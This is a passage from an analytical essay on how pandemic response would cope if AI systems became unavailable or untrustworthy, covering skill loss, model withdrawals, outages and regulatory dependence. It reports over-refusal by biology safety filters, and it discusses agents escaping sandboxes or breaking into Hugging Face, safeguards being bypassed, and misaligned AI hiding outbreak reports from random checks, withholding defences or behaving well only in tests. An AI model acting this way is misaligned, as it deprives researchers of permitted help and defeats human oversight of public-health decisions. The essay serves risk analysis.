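That clause is the closest any existing rule comes to requiring a fallback, and weakening it in the revision would be a mistake. It has two gaps. A company can comply by keeping a second computer, which might run the same AI model and fail for the same reason. The clause also lets the company decide, according to risk, how quickly the alternative must be ready. A month may be reasonable for a drug with half a year's supply in the warehouse, but it is far too long for a pandemic vaccine.

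Even a plant with the valves, forms and staff to run without AI might not be allowed to do so. Regulators approve a product together with the way the company makes it. If every batch they had seen came from a process under AI control, the company would probably have to prove that batches made under the old fixed rule were just as good. It could do that in a quiet year by making a few batches without the model and testing them. Doing it during a pandemic would delay supply, because the sterility test alone takes two weeks.

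## How fast is capacity lost, and how long does it take to rebuild?

A sterility test takes two weeks, which is short compared with the time it takes to rebuild a team or a plant that no longer exists. Premise 3 of the argument is that people can't rebuild either within the time a pandemic allows. In 2020, reaching a first trial dose took 66 days and reaching a Western authorisation took 327. Nobody has yet had to rebuild pandemic capacity that AI displaced, so the evidence comes from products whose makers stopped production for other reasons. These cases show how long it takes people to restart work they have stopped doing and what delays them, but not how likely AI is to cause such a loss.

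### What written records leave out

Written records help preserve capacity, but they don't fully capture tacit knowledge. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, explains that some of this knowledge belongs to a single person, who may not realise that an experiment succeeds because of one of her habits. A colleague can pick up the habit by working beside her for a long time, often without either of them noticing. Teams also have knowledge that no member fully possesses, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. A health agency that moved its ten outbreak analysts to ten different departments would still employ all of them, but it might lose much of what they could do together.

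People also need to adapt written instructions to each new site, because the water, reagents, equipment and staff's experience differ from those in the original laboratory. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence comes from past weapons programmes, in which factories received detailed protocols and samples but could not make the product until scientists from the original site came to work with them. Vaccine makers would probably learn faster, since they can openly hire consultants and ask colleagues for help.

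In her article, she mainly argues that AI instructions will not turn untrained people into weapon makers, because instructions don't confer laboratory skill and a beginner can't tell when the instructions are wrong. If she is right, AI instructions will not quickly turn untrained people into vaccine makers either.

The US nuclear weapons programme had trouble with tacit knowledge when it tried to make more Fogbank, a classified material it needed to refurbish the W76 warheads on the Navy's submarine missiles. The agency in charge of the warheads made Fogbank in the 1980s and then closed the plant. Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts* quotes an audit which found that the agency had kept few records and that almost all the staff who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left by the time it needed more. The auditors, from the US Government Accountability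 Office, reported in March 2009 that the first refurbished warhead had been delayed from September 2007 to September 2008, and that the agency had spent $69 million on the production problems. The whole effort took more than a year, because the delay counts only the time beyond the original schedule.

Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, a comment on a 2009 article from the Los Alamos laboratory, attributes the trouble to an impurity. If the original workers never knew that the impurity mattered, even complete records would not have mentioned it.

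People disagree about how much of the delay came from lost knowledge. According to a commentary from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, poor planning and management mattered at least as much. GAO found that the agency had a plan for reducing the risk but did not carry it out effectively. The agency replied that such problems are normal when anyone starts making a complex material, and that the new Fogbank is at least as good as the old. People did recover the skill, but they had several laboratories to draw on and were not under the time pressure of an epidemic.

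### The US military's adenovirus vaccine

The US military lost a working vaccine in the 1990s and needed more than a decade to get it back. The vaccine protects against adenovirus types 4 and 7, which spread easily in crowded barracks and cause fever, coughing and sometimes pneumonia. In the 1950s and 1960s, about half of all recruits fell ill with acute respiratory disease, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Protecting Our Forces* (2002). In 1971, the military began routinely giving recruits the vaccine as tablets, and adenovirus infections fell by more than 90%. Wyeth was the only company that made the tablets, and the military was their only buyer.

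The Department of Defense's fact sheet *Adenovirus Vaccine* (2004) describes how the supply ended. In November 1984, Wyeth warned the department that it needed a new facility and would continue production only as long as its old equipment worked. The department approached other manufacturers, but none was interested. In December 1995, Wyeth estimated that a new production line would take two years to build and another year to approve, at a cost of $3 million to $5 million. The department decided not to pay. Production stopped between 1994 and 1996, depending on the account, and the last stocks ran out in 1999.

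The vaccine's success made it easy to neglect. By the U.S. Army's own account, the illness had become a memory, so the plant did not get the money it needed for maintenance. The Air Force had stopped using the vaccine in 1987 and afterwards saw only sporadic cases. But when Russell, Hawksworth and colleagues monitored eight training centres after the vaccine ran out, in *Vaccine-Preventable Adenoviral Respiratory Illness in US Military Recruits, 1999-2004*, the Air Force centre had the highest rate of feverish respiratory illness.

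The disease had started to return while the military was still rationing its last doses. *Large, persistent epidemic of adenovirus type 4-associated acute respiratory disease* (Hendrix, Lindner and colleagues, 1999) describes a 1997 epidemic at Fort Jackson in South Carolina that put more than 1,000 trainees in hospital and declined when vaccination resumed. Russell and colleagues estimated that the eight centres had 73,748 adenovirus cases in the five years from July 1999, or nearly 15,000 a year. They thought the true number could be up to three times higher, because many recruits avoid the clinic for fear of falling behind in training.

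Eight service members died. Potter, Cantrell and colleagues found no adenovirus-associated deaths between 1975 and 1998, but caution that differences in surveillance and laboratory testing make the periods hard to compare (*Adenovirus-associated Deaths in US Military during Postvaccination Period, 1999–2010*, 2012). Russell and colleagues put the cost of the illness at about $21.5 million a year, more than four times Wyeth's highest estimate for the new production line.

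In November 2000 an Institute of Medicine committee told the Army that the $14 million it had set aside would not attract a capable manufacturer. The committee warned that no vaccine would be available within three years, even if everything stayed on schedule. The FDA had approved Wyeth's vaccine in 1980, but a new manufacturer would have to go through the full approval process.

Barr Laboratories won the contract in 2001. It built a plant, started the first human trial in 2004 and began the final one, with about 4,000 volunteers, in 2006. The FDA licensed the vaccine in March 2011, and recruits began receiving it that autumn, 12 years after stocks ran out and about 15 years after production stopped.

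The schedule slipped and the cost rose. In 2004 the Department of Defense expected to have vaccine in 2006, and Russell and colleagues later expected it by 2008. Industrial Info Resources' *Barr Labs Builds Virginia Vaccine Plant* (2003) reported a contract worth $35 million, but by October 2006 it was worth $68.9 million, according to Defense Industry Daily (2006). The later figure is almost 14 times Wyeth's highest estimate, without counting the cost of the illness. The new vaccine worked as well as the old one. Clemmons, McCormic and colleagues (2017), in *Acute Respiratory Disease in US Army Trainees 3 Years after Reintroduction*, found that the rate of acute respiratory disease among Army trainees in 2014 was about a seventh of the 2010 rate.

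### Why it took ten years

Lost know-how was probably not the main cause of the delay. The government gave Wyeth's manufacturing instructions to Barr and told it to use the same methods. Wyeth also supplied materials and technical information, according to *Restoring Adenovirus Vaccine* (Towle, 2014), an account by people who worked on the project. Towle says the task still involved more than transferring a technology, because the process had to meet newer manufacturing standards. But much of the decade went on building a plant, running trials and getting approval.

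A government facing a pandemic could do much of this faster. Barr's final trial began more than four years before the FDA's decision, whereas Moderna's phase 3 trial began only 128 days before Britain authorised the Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine. The military also paid for the work in stages, committing to the later trials only after the first had succeeded. In its fact sheet, the Department of Defense acknowledged that more money could in theory have sped up the trials, though it couldn't say by how much.

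Construction is harder to speed up. Wyeth thought a new production line would take two years to build, and Barr needed about that long for its plant. Either would have taken more than twice the 327 days. Companies can avoid some of this wait if another suitable plant still has the equipment and the people. For Barr's first trial, a contractor grew the virus and an Army research institute freeze-dried it in its pilot plant.

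Barr also had advantages that a company might not have in a pandemic. The vaccine's design had worked for 25 years, the previous manufacturer cooperated, and the rest of the drug industry was running normally. If many plants had to stop using the same AI system, they would all need engineers and spare parts at the same time.

The adenovirus vaccine also shows how a stockpile can hide a loss. Recruits continued to receive tablets for several years after production stopped, so the loss made little difference at first. A library of AI-made vaccine designs could hide a loss in the same way. Scientists could use the designs for years, and might not discover that nobody could make new ones until a virus appeared that was unlike any in the library.

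The vaccine's supply was still insecure after its return. More than five years later, the Army warned that its only supplier could stop production when the contract ended, and that the viruses in the tablets came from Scotland. The Army was paying another company to develop a second version. In *History of the restoration of adenovirus type 4 and type 7 vaccine*, Hoke and Snyder (2013) call keeping the vaccine available "a formidable challenge". They also observe that the better a vaccine works, the sooner people forget they need it, in a passage quoted in BioPharma-Reporter's *US military strikes deal to secure adenovirus shots from Teva* (2015).

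A team that is rebuilding independent capacity also has to relearn procedures, such as when to give a vaccine. In 2024 the Marine Corps training centre in San Diego had 212 adenovirus cases, 28 of which needed hospital treatment, because it vaccinated recruits on their eleventh day instead of their first. *Vaccine-Preventable Outbreak of Acute Respiratory Illness and Pneumonia Associated with Adenovirus* (Van Airsdale, Peretti and colleagues, 2025) reports that masks, cleaning and separating the sick barely slowed the outbreak. It subsided after the centre moved vaccination to the first day.

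### How quickly a team shrinks

Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that removing an AI system does not restore the human skill it displaced. He calls the lasting loss "capability debris". His paper is conceptual and measures nobody's skill, but it cites the Finnish accountants, who needed about two years and plenty of help to recover theirs. He also notes that people find out little after a system is withdrawn. For example, Amazon dropped an experimental AI tool for rating job applicants, and no independent account shows how the tool had affected the recruiters' judgement.

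Frimpong adds that an AI system's output often stays in an organisation's records after the system is removed. Staff who relearn their work from those records could also learn the AI's mistakes. For example, a surveillance team that trained new analysts on five years of AI-sorted reports would teach them to overlook whatever the AI had missed.

Meanwhile, experienced people retire or change jobs. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how fast a team could shrink. Suppose a country has 100 vaccine designers who can work without AI, 10% of them leave each year, and nobody trains replacements because AI now does the designing. After n years, the number left is:

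100 × 0.9ⁿ

About 48 people remain after 7 years and 31 after 11. No single year looks like a crisis, because only ten people leave in the first year and fewer leave each year after that.

Now suppose the government notices after 11 years and then recruits 15 people every year. Each year's total is nine-tenths of the previous year's, plus 15. The team grows to 43 in year 12, 54 in year 13 and about 80 in year 16. Only about 19 of those 80 were there at the start. If a recruit needs three years to become fully competent, only about 39 of the 80 designers are fully competent in year 16.

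In a pandemic, the government could try to hire all the replacements at once. To get back to 100 people within a year, it would need about 72 recruits, and each of the 28 remaining experts would have to train two or three of them while also working on the vaccine. The recruits' three years of training would take more than three times as long as the period between the release of the Covid-19 sequence and the British authorisation of a vaccine.

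The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If only 5% left each year, 57 would remain after 11 years. Some who left might return in an emergency, especially if they left recently. The calculation also assumes that those who stay keep their skills, which is too optimistic if they have spent 11 years approving an AI system's designs.

A shrinking workforce matters more for some kinds of work than for others. Thirty-one good designers may well be enough to design one vaccine, since they can share the result with every factory in the world. A country that had lost two-thirds of its contact tracers would be in more trouble, because each tracer can follow only a limited number of cases. But governments can train contact tracers much faster than vaccine designers, so a shortage of tracers would be easier to fix.

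### Can AI replace hands-on skill?

AI might shorten the training itself. The best evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial in which 153 people with almost no laboratory experience tried to learn biology tasks. They had access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. About half could use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, and the rest could use only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to choose.

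The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the trial found no sign that AI helped people complete all three. There were signs that AI helped them make progress. For example, 69% of those with AI succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% of the others, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI also grew the cells about six days sooner, and they generally got further through the steps of the tasks. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

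So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the group without AI to complete the core tasks. At the completion rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result counts against the idea that a chatbot can quickly turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it doesn't show that AI is useless to them.

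The participants' habits suggest why. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample free of bacteria. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and reagents. People with AI first requested materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. This fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that beginners struggle to judge the advice they get.

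In the trial, more than half of the people without AI learned to grow human cells within eight weeks, with no teacher. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be much harder, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. A country that kept its laboratories and a few experienced teachers could probably train staff for some routine work in a couple of months, which would be fast enough to help in a pandemic. Training people to carry out a long series of tasks would take much longer.

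Much better AI models have appeared since mid-2025, and people have become more used to them. Newer models may make fewer mistakes with genetic sequences, and a system with a camera could correct a trainee's technique as she worked. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate what later systems can do. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to be public, and it is quite possible that AI tutors can already cut training times substantially.

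But an AI tutor helps only if people still have a working AI that they trust. If a company stopped supplying one vaccine design system, scientists could use a different model to relearn the older methods. If a factory's control model failed, operators could use a general-purpose assistant running on the plant's own computers to learn the fixed rule that the control model had replaced. If one attack or fault disabled every AI system, or if nobody knew which ones to trust, people would have to learn from textbooks, old videos and whoever still remembered how to do the work.

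Even a trustworthy tutor can't give quick feedback on every skill. A trainee learning to grow cells can check under a microscope the next day whether they are alive, but one learning to spot outbreaks may dismiss a report of a few pneumonia cases and not find out for weeks that she was wrong. She could practise on records of past outbreaks, where the outcome is known, but only if someone had kept the raw reports, including those the AI had filtered out.

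## What happens if the AI is unavailable during a pandemic?

The time people need to relearn a skill matters only if AI is unavailable when they need that skill. An AI system might fail on purpose because it pursues aims of its own, but AI that works as intended can also become unavailable if a server breaks down, a government bans the model, or the company that runs it withdraws it. Several such interruptions happened in 2026. None is known to have delayed a vaccine or hidden an outbreak, so they are better evidence of how AI can become unavailable than of how much harm that would do.

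### A government order

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable AI model it had made generally available. Three days later nobody outside the company could use it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US government had placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. They took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

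The order was about cybersecurity, not biology. By Anthropic's account, researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find flaws in software and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested could write the same code. In a statement quoted in Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* (2026), it objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over such a narrow problem. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and most users regained access the next day. Customers using Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited longer.

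Few people could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, and they could still use Anthropic's older models. A vaccine team that had worked with it for a year would have lost much more. The order was also aimed at foreigners. If AI companies could check users' nationality, a similar order during a pandemic would cut off scientists in London or Kigali but leave American scientists with the AI. The government approved some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, four days before the controls ended.

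Fable 5 also worked differently when it came back. Anthropic had added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and acknowledged that the classifier would block more harmless coding requests than before. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that the group BridgeMind reran its tests and saw the debugging score fall from 86.2 to 25.9, though nobody has independently verified those figures. Even so, a surveillance team that had used Fable 5 to maintain its software would have needed to retest its procedures before relying on them.

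### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, interrupted its work twice in the following months. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. In response, OpenAI paused some use of its most advanced models inside its research computing clusters. In August it announced a two-week pause in training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* states that this was not a pause on all customer-facing products.

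Customers seem to have kept their access during the September pause, although it sounded more serious for them. OpenAI announced that it would stop training and evaluating its most capable models, and stop running them with tools (software that a model can operate), because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes how OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted research systems, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it was also resuming "internal inference", which means running the models inside the company, and this suggests that the pause applied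 only to its own use of them.

OpenAI will probably pause training again. Under its new procedures, a monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the training run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This would barely affect a health agency, because it delays future models and leaves current ones running. A bigger disruption would come if a company found the same behaviour in a model already in use and had to withdraw it.

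### Safety filters that refuse virology

AI can also be unavailable to people working on a pandemic while everyone else continues to use it. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to develop a live vaccine, and someone planning an attack might ask for help with the same task. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because its tests indicated the model could significantly help someone trying to do harm. An update in August reduced these blocks by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

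*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such filters stop legitimate work. It gave 61 tasks adapted from published research to 16 pairings of an AI model with software that lets it act as an agent. One task was to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as someone developing an antivenom would. The agents refused between 7% and 74% of these tasks, depending on the agent. They also received 46 tasks with a hidden hazard, such as a request to produce a protein that is identified as a toxin only in the attached file. Most agents refused these tasks less often than the legitimate ones.

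This is probably because the filters react to words. Most refusals came from a filter that the provider applies before the model reasons about the task. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks and the model itself refused only another 4%.

A refusal does more damage when AI is carrying out a series of steps, because a single refusal ends the whole process, as Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) point out in *RefusalBench*. Suppose a vaccine design takes 20 steps and the AI has a 4% chance of refusing each one. If the refusals are independent, the AI will finish only 44% of the time (0.96²⁰). In practice they are unlikely to be independent, since a filter that reacts to a virus's name will probably block many of the steps.

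These results exaggerate the problem for biology as a whole. Wintermute and colleagues chose many tasks containing words likely to trigger a filter. Both studies are also preprints written mostly or entirely by company staff. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models and found that most answered the large majority of harmless biology questions. But pandemic work is concentrated in the topics where filters are strictest. In Wintermute and colleagues' results, the gap between refusals of legitimate tasks and refusals of hidden hazards widened as the work involved more dangerous organisms, at least up to the second-highest of the four laboratory safety levels.

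No biodefence team is publicly known to have abandoned or delayed a project because of a filter. In the closest documented case, described in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, Anthropic closed scientists' accounts. One scientist had asked for help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study how it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the researchers meant harm, but they had hidden their purpose and bypassed its regional restrictions on Claude.

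Companies are making exceptions for scientists they have vetted. OpenAI admits that its safeguards can cause "high friction" for legitimate researchers, and its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. Anthropic has enrolled the first participants in a programme developed with the US government, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*. CEPI is working with the philanthropy Sentinel Bio on rules for who may use its planned Pandemic Preparedness Engine. These schemes will help laboratories that apply in advance, but a hospital laboratory in the country where an outbreak starts may have no agreement with any of these organisations, and vetting it could take too long.

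If an AI model's filter has always blocked virology, the model hasn't caused virologists to lose skill, because they have had to work without it. They are at greater risk if a model helps them for years and its filter then starts blocking their work, which can happen with an ordinary update. Weidener and colleagues scored how well each model's refusals separated risky prompts from harmless ones, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions.

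### Withdrawn and retired models

Companies also withdraw models for commercial reasons. A week after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic planned to remove it from standard subscriptions and charge for each use instead. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the change from 8 to 12 July after users complained. An Anthropic engineer said the company would restore the model to subscriptions when "capacity allows". Capacity could be even scarcer in a pandemic, when laboratories and health agencies around the world would want more of it.

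Older models become unavailable because companies replace them. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Model release notes* that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two smaller models would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave users 15 days' notice. In May, it announced that it would retire another model, o3, with 90 days' notice. These dates applied to ChatGPT, and organisations that connect a model to their own software often have longer.

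A retired model's replacement is usually better, but a team that tested its procedure on the old model doesn't know how the new one will perform on the same task. A surveillance agency could run last year's articles through the new model and compare what the two models flag, which might take a few days. A drug company would need longer, because the draft European rules would require it to test the new model before any critical use.

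### Outages and the attack on Merck

Technical outages are usually short. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, made ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users for several hours. An outbreak analyst could catch up the next morning, but cells in a bioreactor can't go that long without oxygen. A manufacturing plant therefore needs controls that work without an internet connection.

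Disruption from cyberattacks can last much longer. The closest precedent in vaccine production is an attack on the US drug company Merck, which did not involve AI. On 27 June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread around the world from an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, scrambling data and making computers unusable. It disrupted manufacturing, research and sales at Merck, one of its many victims. A month later, Merck told investors that it had largely restored packaging and partly restored formulation, the stage at which it turns active ingredients into finished medicines. It was still not producing those ingredients in bulk.

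Merck makes Gardasil 9, a vaccine against the human papillomavirus, which can cause cervical cancer. To keep supplying it, the company borrowed doses from a CDC stockpile. The borrowing reduced Merck's sales that quarter by about $240 million. Merck said it borrowed the doses because of the production shutdown and higher demand than it had planned for. It returned some by the end of the year and the rest in 2018.

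Merck's staff still had the skill and equipment to make vaccines, but they had lost the ordinary computers that connected everything. A plant whose operators had also lost the skill would probably take longer to recover. The stockpile covered the shortfall because Gardasil 9 was already on the market, but there would be no doses to borrow in the first months of a pandemic caused by a new virus.

### Two weeks without AI

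An interruption can do much more harm at some times than at others. Suppose AI is unavailable for two weeks, either while scientists are designing a protein vaccine or while factories are making it. The numbers here are invented. The factories harvest one batch of 10 million doses a week. A batch takes six weeks from thawing the cells to harvest, so six batches are growing at any time.

If the designers wait for the AI to return, every later step is delayed by two weeks. Once production is running, 20 million fewer doses will have been made by any given date. The actual loss may be smaller, because trial sites and factories can use the extra time to prepare, and another team may have a design ready. In 2020, for example, several teams worked in parallel.

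How many doses the factories lose depends on how well operators can run the tanks without AI. If they can switch to a fixed feeding rule that yields a fifth less vaccine, the factories lose about 4 million doses in total across the two harvests during the interruption. If nobody can control the tanks, the cells in all six batches may die. The factories would then miss those two harvests and five more while they grow new cells from frozen stock, losing 70 million doses. Factories that were already running at full capacity can't make up the lost doses later.

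For an mRNA vaccine, the worst case is milder. Making the mRNA takes only hours, so a plant loses little work in progress and can restart quickly. Two lost weeks of production would then mean only a little over 20 million fewer doses, about the same loss as from the delay in design.

The harm depends on whose doses are delayed or lost, as well as how many. A delay in design postpones the first doses, which would normally go to the people most at risk, while an interruption in production affects people due to be vaccinated later. Even so, losing 70 million doses is probably worse than getting every dose two weeks late. For vaccines grown in cells, a production fallback therefore deserves more money than a design fallback if the interruption is short. If AI were gone for a year and nobody could design a vaccine without it, the factories would have no vaccine to make.

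People also won't know at the start how long an interruption will last. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June, users had no date for its return. Suppose a team can produce a design without AI in three weeks. If the team starts immediately, it will finish in three weeks, however long the AI is unavailable. If it first waits two weeks to see whether the AI comes back, it may not finish for five. The team loses little by starting immediately, because it can stop if the AI returns, but it can do so only if its members still have the skill.

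### Would another provider help?

Losing all AI models at once seems unlikely, because several companies sell capable ones and anyone can download others and run them on their own computers. When Fable 5 disappeared in 2026, only one provider was affected, and people could still use OpenAI's models or Anthropic's older ones. Switching models can also help when a filter blocks a request, since Weidener and colleagues found that refusal rates on identical prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across 19 models.

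Downloaded models offer even more protection. Their developer can't withdraw, retire or reprice a copy that someone already has, and a provider's filter doesn't screen what people do with it. But a team that plans to download a model in an emergency depends on a site such as Hugging Face, which the OpenAI agents broke into in July. The team also needs a model good enough for the task, computers that can run it, and someone who knows how.

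Having several providers helps much less if one fault can disable them all, an event engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose three providers are each down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three will be down together for about half a minute a year (0.01³ of the time). If a shared fault also disables all three 0.1% of the time, they will be down together for almost nine hours a year. Adding a fourth provider vulnerable to the same fault would not reduce those nine hours.

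AI companies share such weaknesses. The Cloudflare fault made two competitors unreachable at once, and a fire or power cut at a data centre could do the same if both rented computers there. Competitors may also use the same software. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool built into widely used web software. The flaw could let attackers run their own code on affected systems. The Straits Times reports that developers had fixed the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but did not release a new version at the time.

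A government can also limit access to models from several companies at once. While the US government was restricting Fable 5, it also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to DW. A hospital in another country that had contracts with both companies could have lost the best model from each for the same reason. It would still have had their older models, which would probably have been good enough for most pandemic work.

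A second provider also helps only if people can use its model in their own procedures. An agency that has spent three years adjusting its instructions, thresholds and staff training to one model can buy access to another in an afternoon, but it still has to find out what the new one fails to detect. A vaccine plant would have to test the replacement and might need a regulator's agreement. Both could do this work before a pandemic and keep the second model ready.

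Having many providers would not help if governments or companies shut down all advanced AI at once. People could still run downloaded models if the shutdown order allowed it or nobody enforced it. But governments would be most likely to order such a shutdown if they no longer trusted the AI, and then people would have reason to doubt the downloaded copies too.

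## What happens if the AI can no longer be trusted?

If governments shut down every advanced AI system, people would at least know that they had to manage without one. It is harder to know what to do when an AI system still works and may well be right, but people have reason to doubt it.

Suppose that in the third week of a pandemic, engineers discover that the AI system that designed the most promising vaccine has been falsifying results in an unrelated project. If health officials discard the vaccine, they may lose weeks over a design that was good, but if they keep it, they may give millions of people something useless or harmful. They can only guess which choice is right unless people can check the AI's work. That capacity is needed in addition to the capacity to act without the AI, which is mainly what people need when a system is lost.

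If people stop trusting a model, they also have to reconsider its past work, such as the designs it added to a vaccine library, the thresholds it set in a surveillance system and the settings it chose for a production line. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026, by contrast, nobody had to throw away what they had already done with it. After a loss of trust, results that people had measured themselves would still stand, so the more of the AI's work they had tested at the time, the less they would have to reconsider.

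### Error, tampering and misalignment

Sometimes people distrust an AI system because it makes unintentional mistakes, like the tool that never rated a packaging fault as high-risk. Such mistakes tend to recur under the same conditions, so people can check for them by testing the system on cases with known answers.

An outsider may also have tampered with the model, its training data or the information it receives. An attacker can choose when the fault appears, so a tampered model could pass every test and fail only when someone asks about a particular virus. But if a health agency has kept a copy from before the attack, it could compare the two versions and go back to the old one.

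If an AI is misaligned, there may be no clean copy to restore, because its unwanted aims would have come from its training. It might also behave well only in tests.

Random checks are also less useful against an AI that hides things on purpose. Staff who read 5% of the articles a surveillance AI discards would learn roughly how often it discards articles by mistake, but they would probably miss a single deliberately hidden article. If the AI had to discard 14 articles to hide an outbreak, the chance that staff would read at least one would be about 51% (1 − 0.95¹⁴). Random checks are much better at catching large deceptions than small ones, and they work only if the AI can't predict which articles people will read.

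### Withheld help

A misaligned AI could also do harm by not suggesting the defence that would have worked, even if nothing it made was faulty. This possibility came up in a debate about *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which a misaligned superintelligence kills most people with biological weapons.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) argues that better defences would make such a complete victory unlikely. He imagines cleaner air reducing transmission fourfold, rapid testing threefold, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. He thinks the combined 18-fold reduction would stop even measles from spreading. These figures are guesses, and Buterin calls his arguments speculative. They also require that the leading AI not control everyone who runs the defences.

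In the comments on Kokotajlo (2025), *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Abram Demski objects that in the scenario all these defences would come from AI, and the best AI systems would be allied. Those systems could fail to produce the most important defence, or produce a poor version of it. Tom Davidson replies that this would be risky for the AI, because human experts could draw up their own list of the 50 most promising defences and compare it with the AI's list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of misalignment.

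Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, doubts this would work. He expects that the AI and its developer could fund many impressive defence projects while neglecting the ones that would stop a takeover, and that people would disagree about whether the gaps proved anything. He accepts that things would be different if the whole company already distrusted its AI.

A single missing idea is weak evidence that an AI is withholding ideas, because an honest AI misses things too. A pattern would be more convincing. If an AI system kept up with experts on nine topics and fell behind only on airborne disease, people would have good reason to investigate. But the comparison works only if the experts can produce a good list of designs without AI, because they need to know what a good design looks like to notice that one is missing.

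### One model at every stage

Each stage of a pandemic response can reveal failures in other stages. Surveillance should show infections among vaccinated people if a vaccine protects poorly, and laboratory tests should detect weak batches from a plant. These safeguards become much weaker if one family of AI models designs the vaccine, reads the outbreak data and runs the plant.

This is a common-cause failure, and it does not require bad intent. Suppose a model misidentifies the part of a new virus that the immune system should learn to recognise. It designs a poor antigen, then attributes the disappointing animal results to the laboratory's technique. Later it discards reports of infections in vaccinated people as probable errors. A misaligned model could do all of this on purpose.

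*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) warns of failures that affect many copies of a model at once because they share the same weights, the numbers set during training. It also describes the circular dependence that arises when AI helps write the software people later use to monitor AI.

The regulator could have the same weakness. The FDA (2026) has given all its staff, including the scientists who review new medicines, an AI tool called Elsa. The law firm Skadden suggests in *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* that companies run their submissions through AI before filing them. If a company and the FDA used the same model, the company would fix the problems the model found, and the FDA's copy would probably miss the rest too. No product is known to have passed FDA review with problems missed in this way.

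A common cause can make it much more likely that a pandemic occurs when AI is unusable, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a pandemic occurs in 2% of years, and AI is unusable 5% of the time because it is either unavailable or untrustworthy. If the two are independent, they coincide in 0.1% of years (0.02 × 0.05). Now suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that a misaligned AI causes a pandemic or deliberately fails during one. This added risk raises the chance of facing a pandemic without usable AI over 30 years from about 3% to about 28%.

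Nearly all of that increase comes from the 1%, and nobody knows the true figure. If it were 0.1%, the total risk would only double, and if it were 0.01%, the risk would hardly change. If the AI failed on purpose only in pandemics that would have happened anyway, the risk could not exceed 2% a year, and the AI would have to fail in half of them to reach 1%. A figure that high therefore makes more sense if you think AI might cause the pandemic itself.

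A pandemic also raises the risk of losing AI in less dramatic ways. Attackers might target AI systems during a pandemic because the damage would be greatest then, and illness might keep technicians at home. If AI were unusable 15% of the time during pandemics, the yearly risk of a pandemic without usable AI would be 0.3%, even with no misalignment.

### What people need in order to check

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) points out that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to step in and enough control to do so. An overseer who is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to prevent it gives other people only an illusion of control. A vaccine reviewer who sees the AI's summary but can't get the raw data would be in that position.

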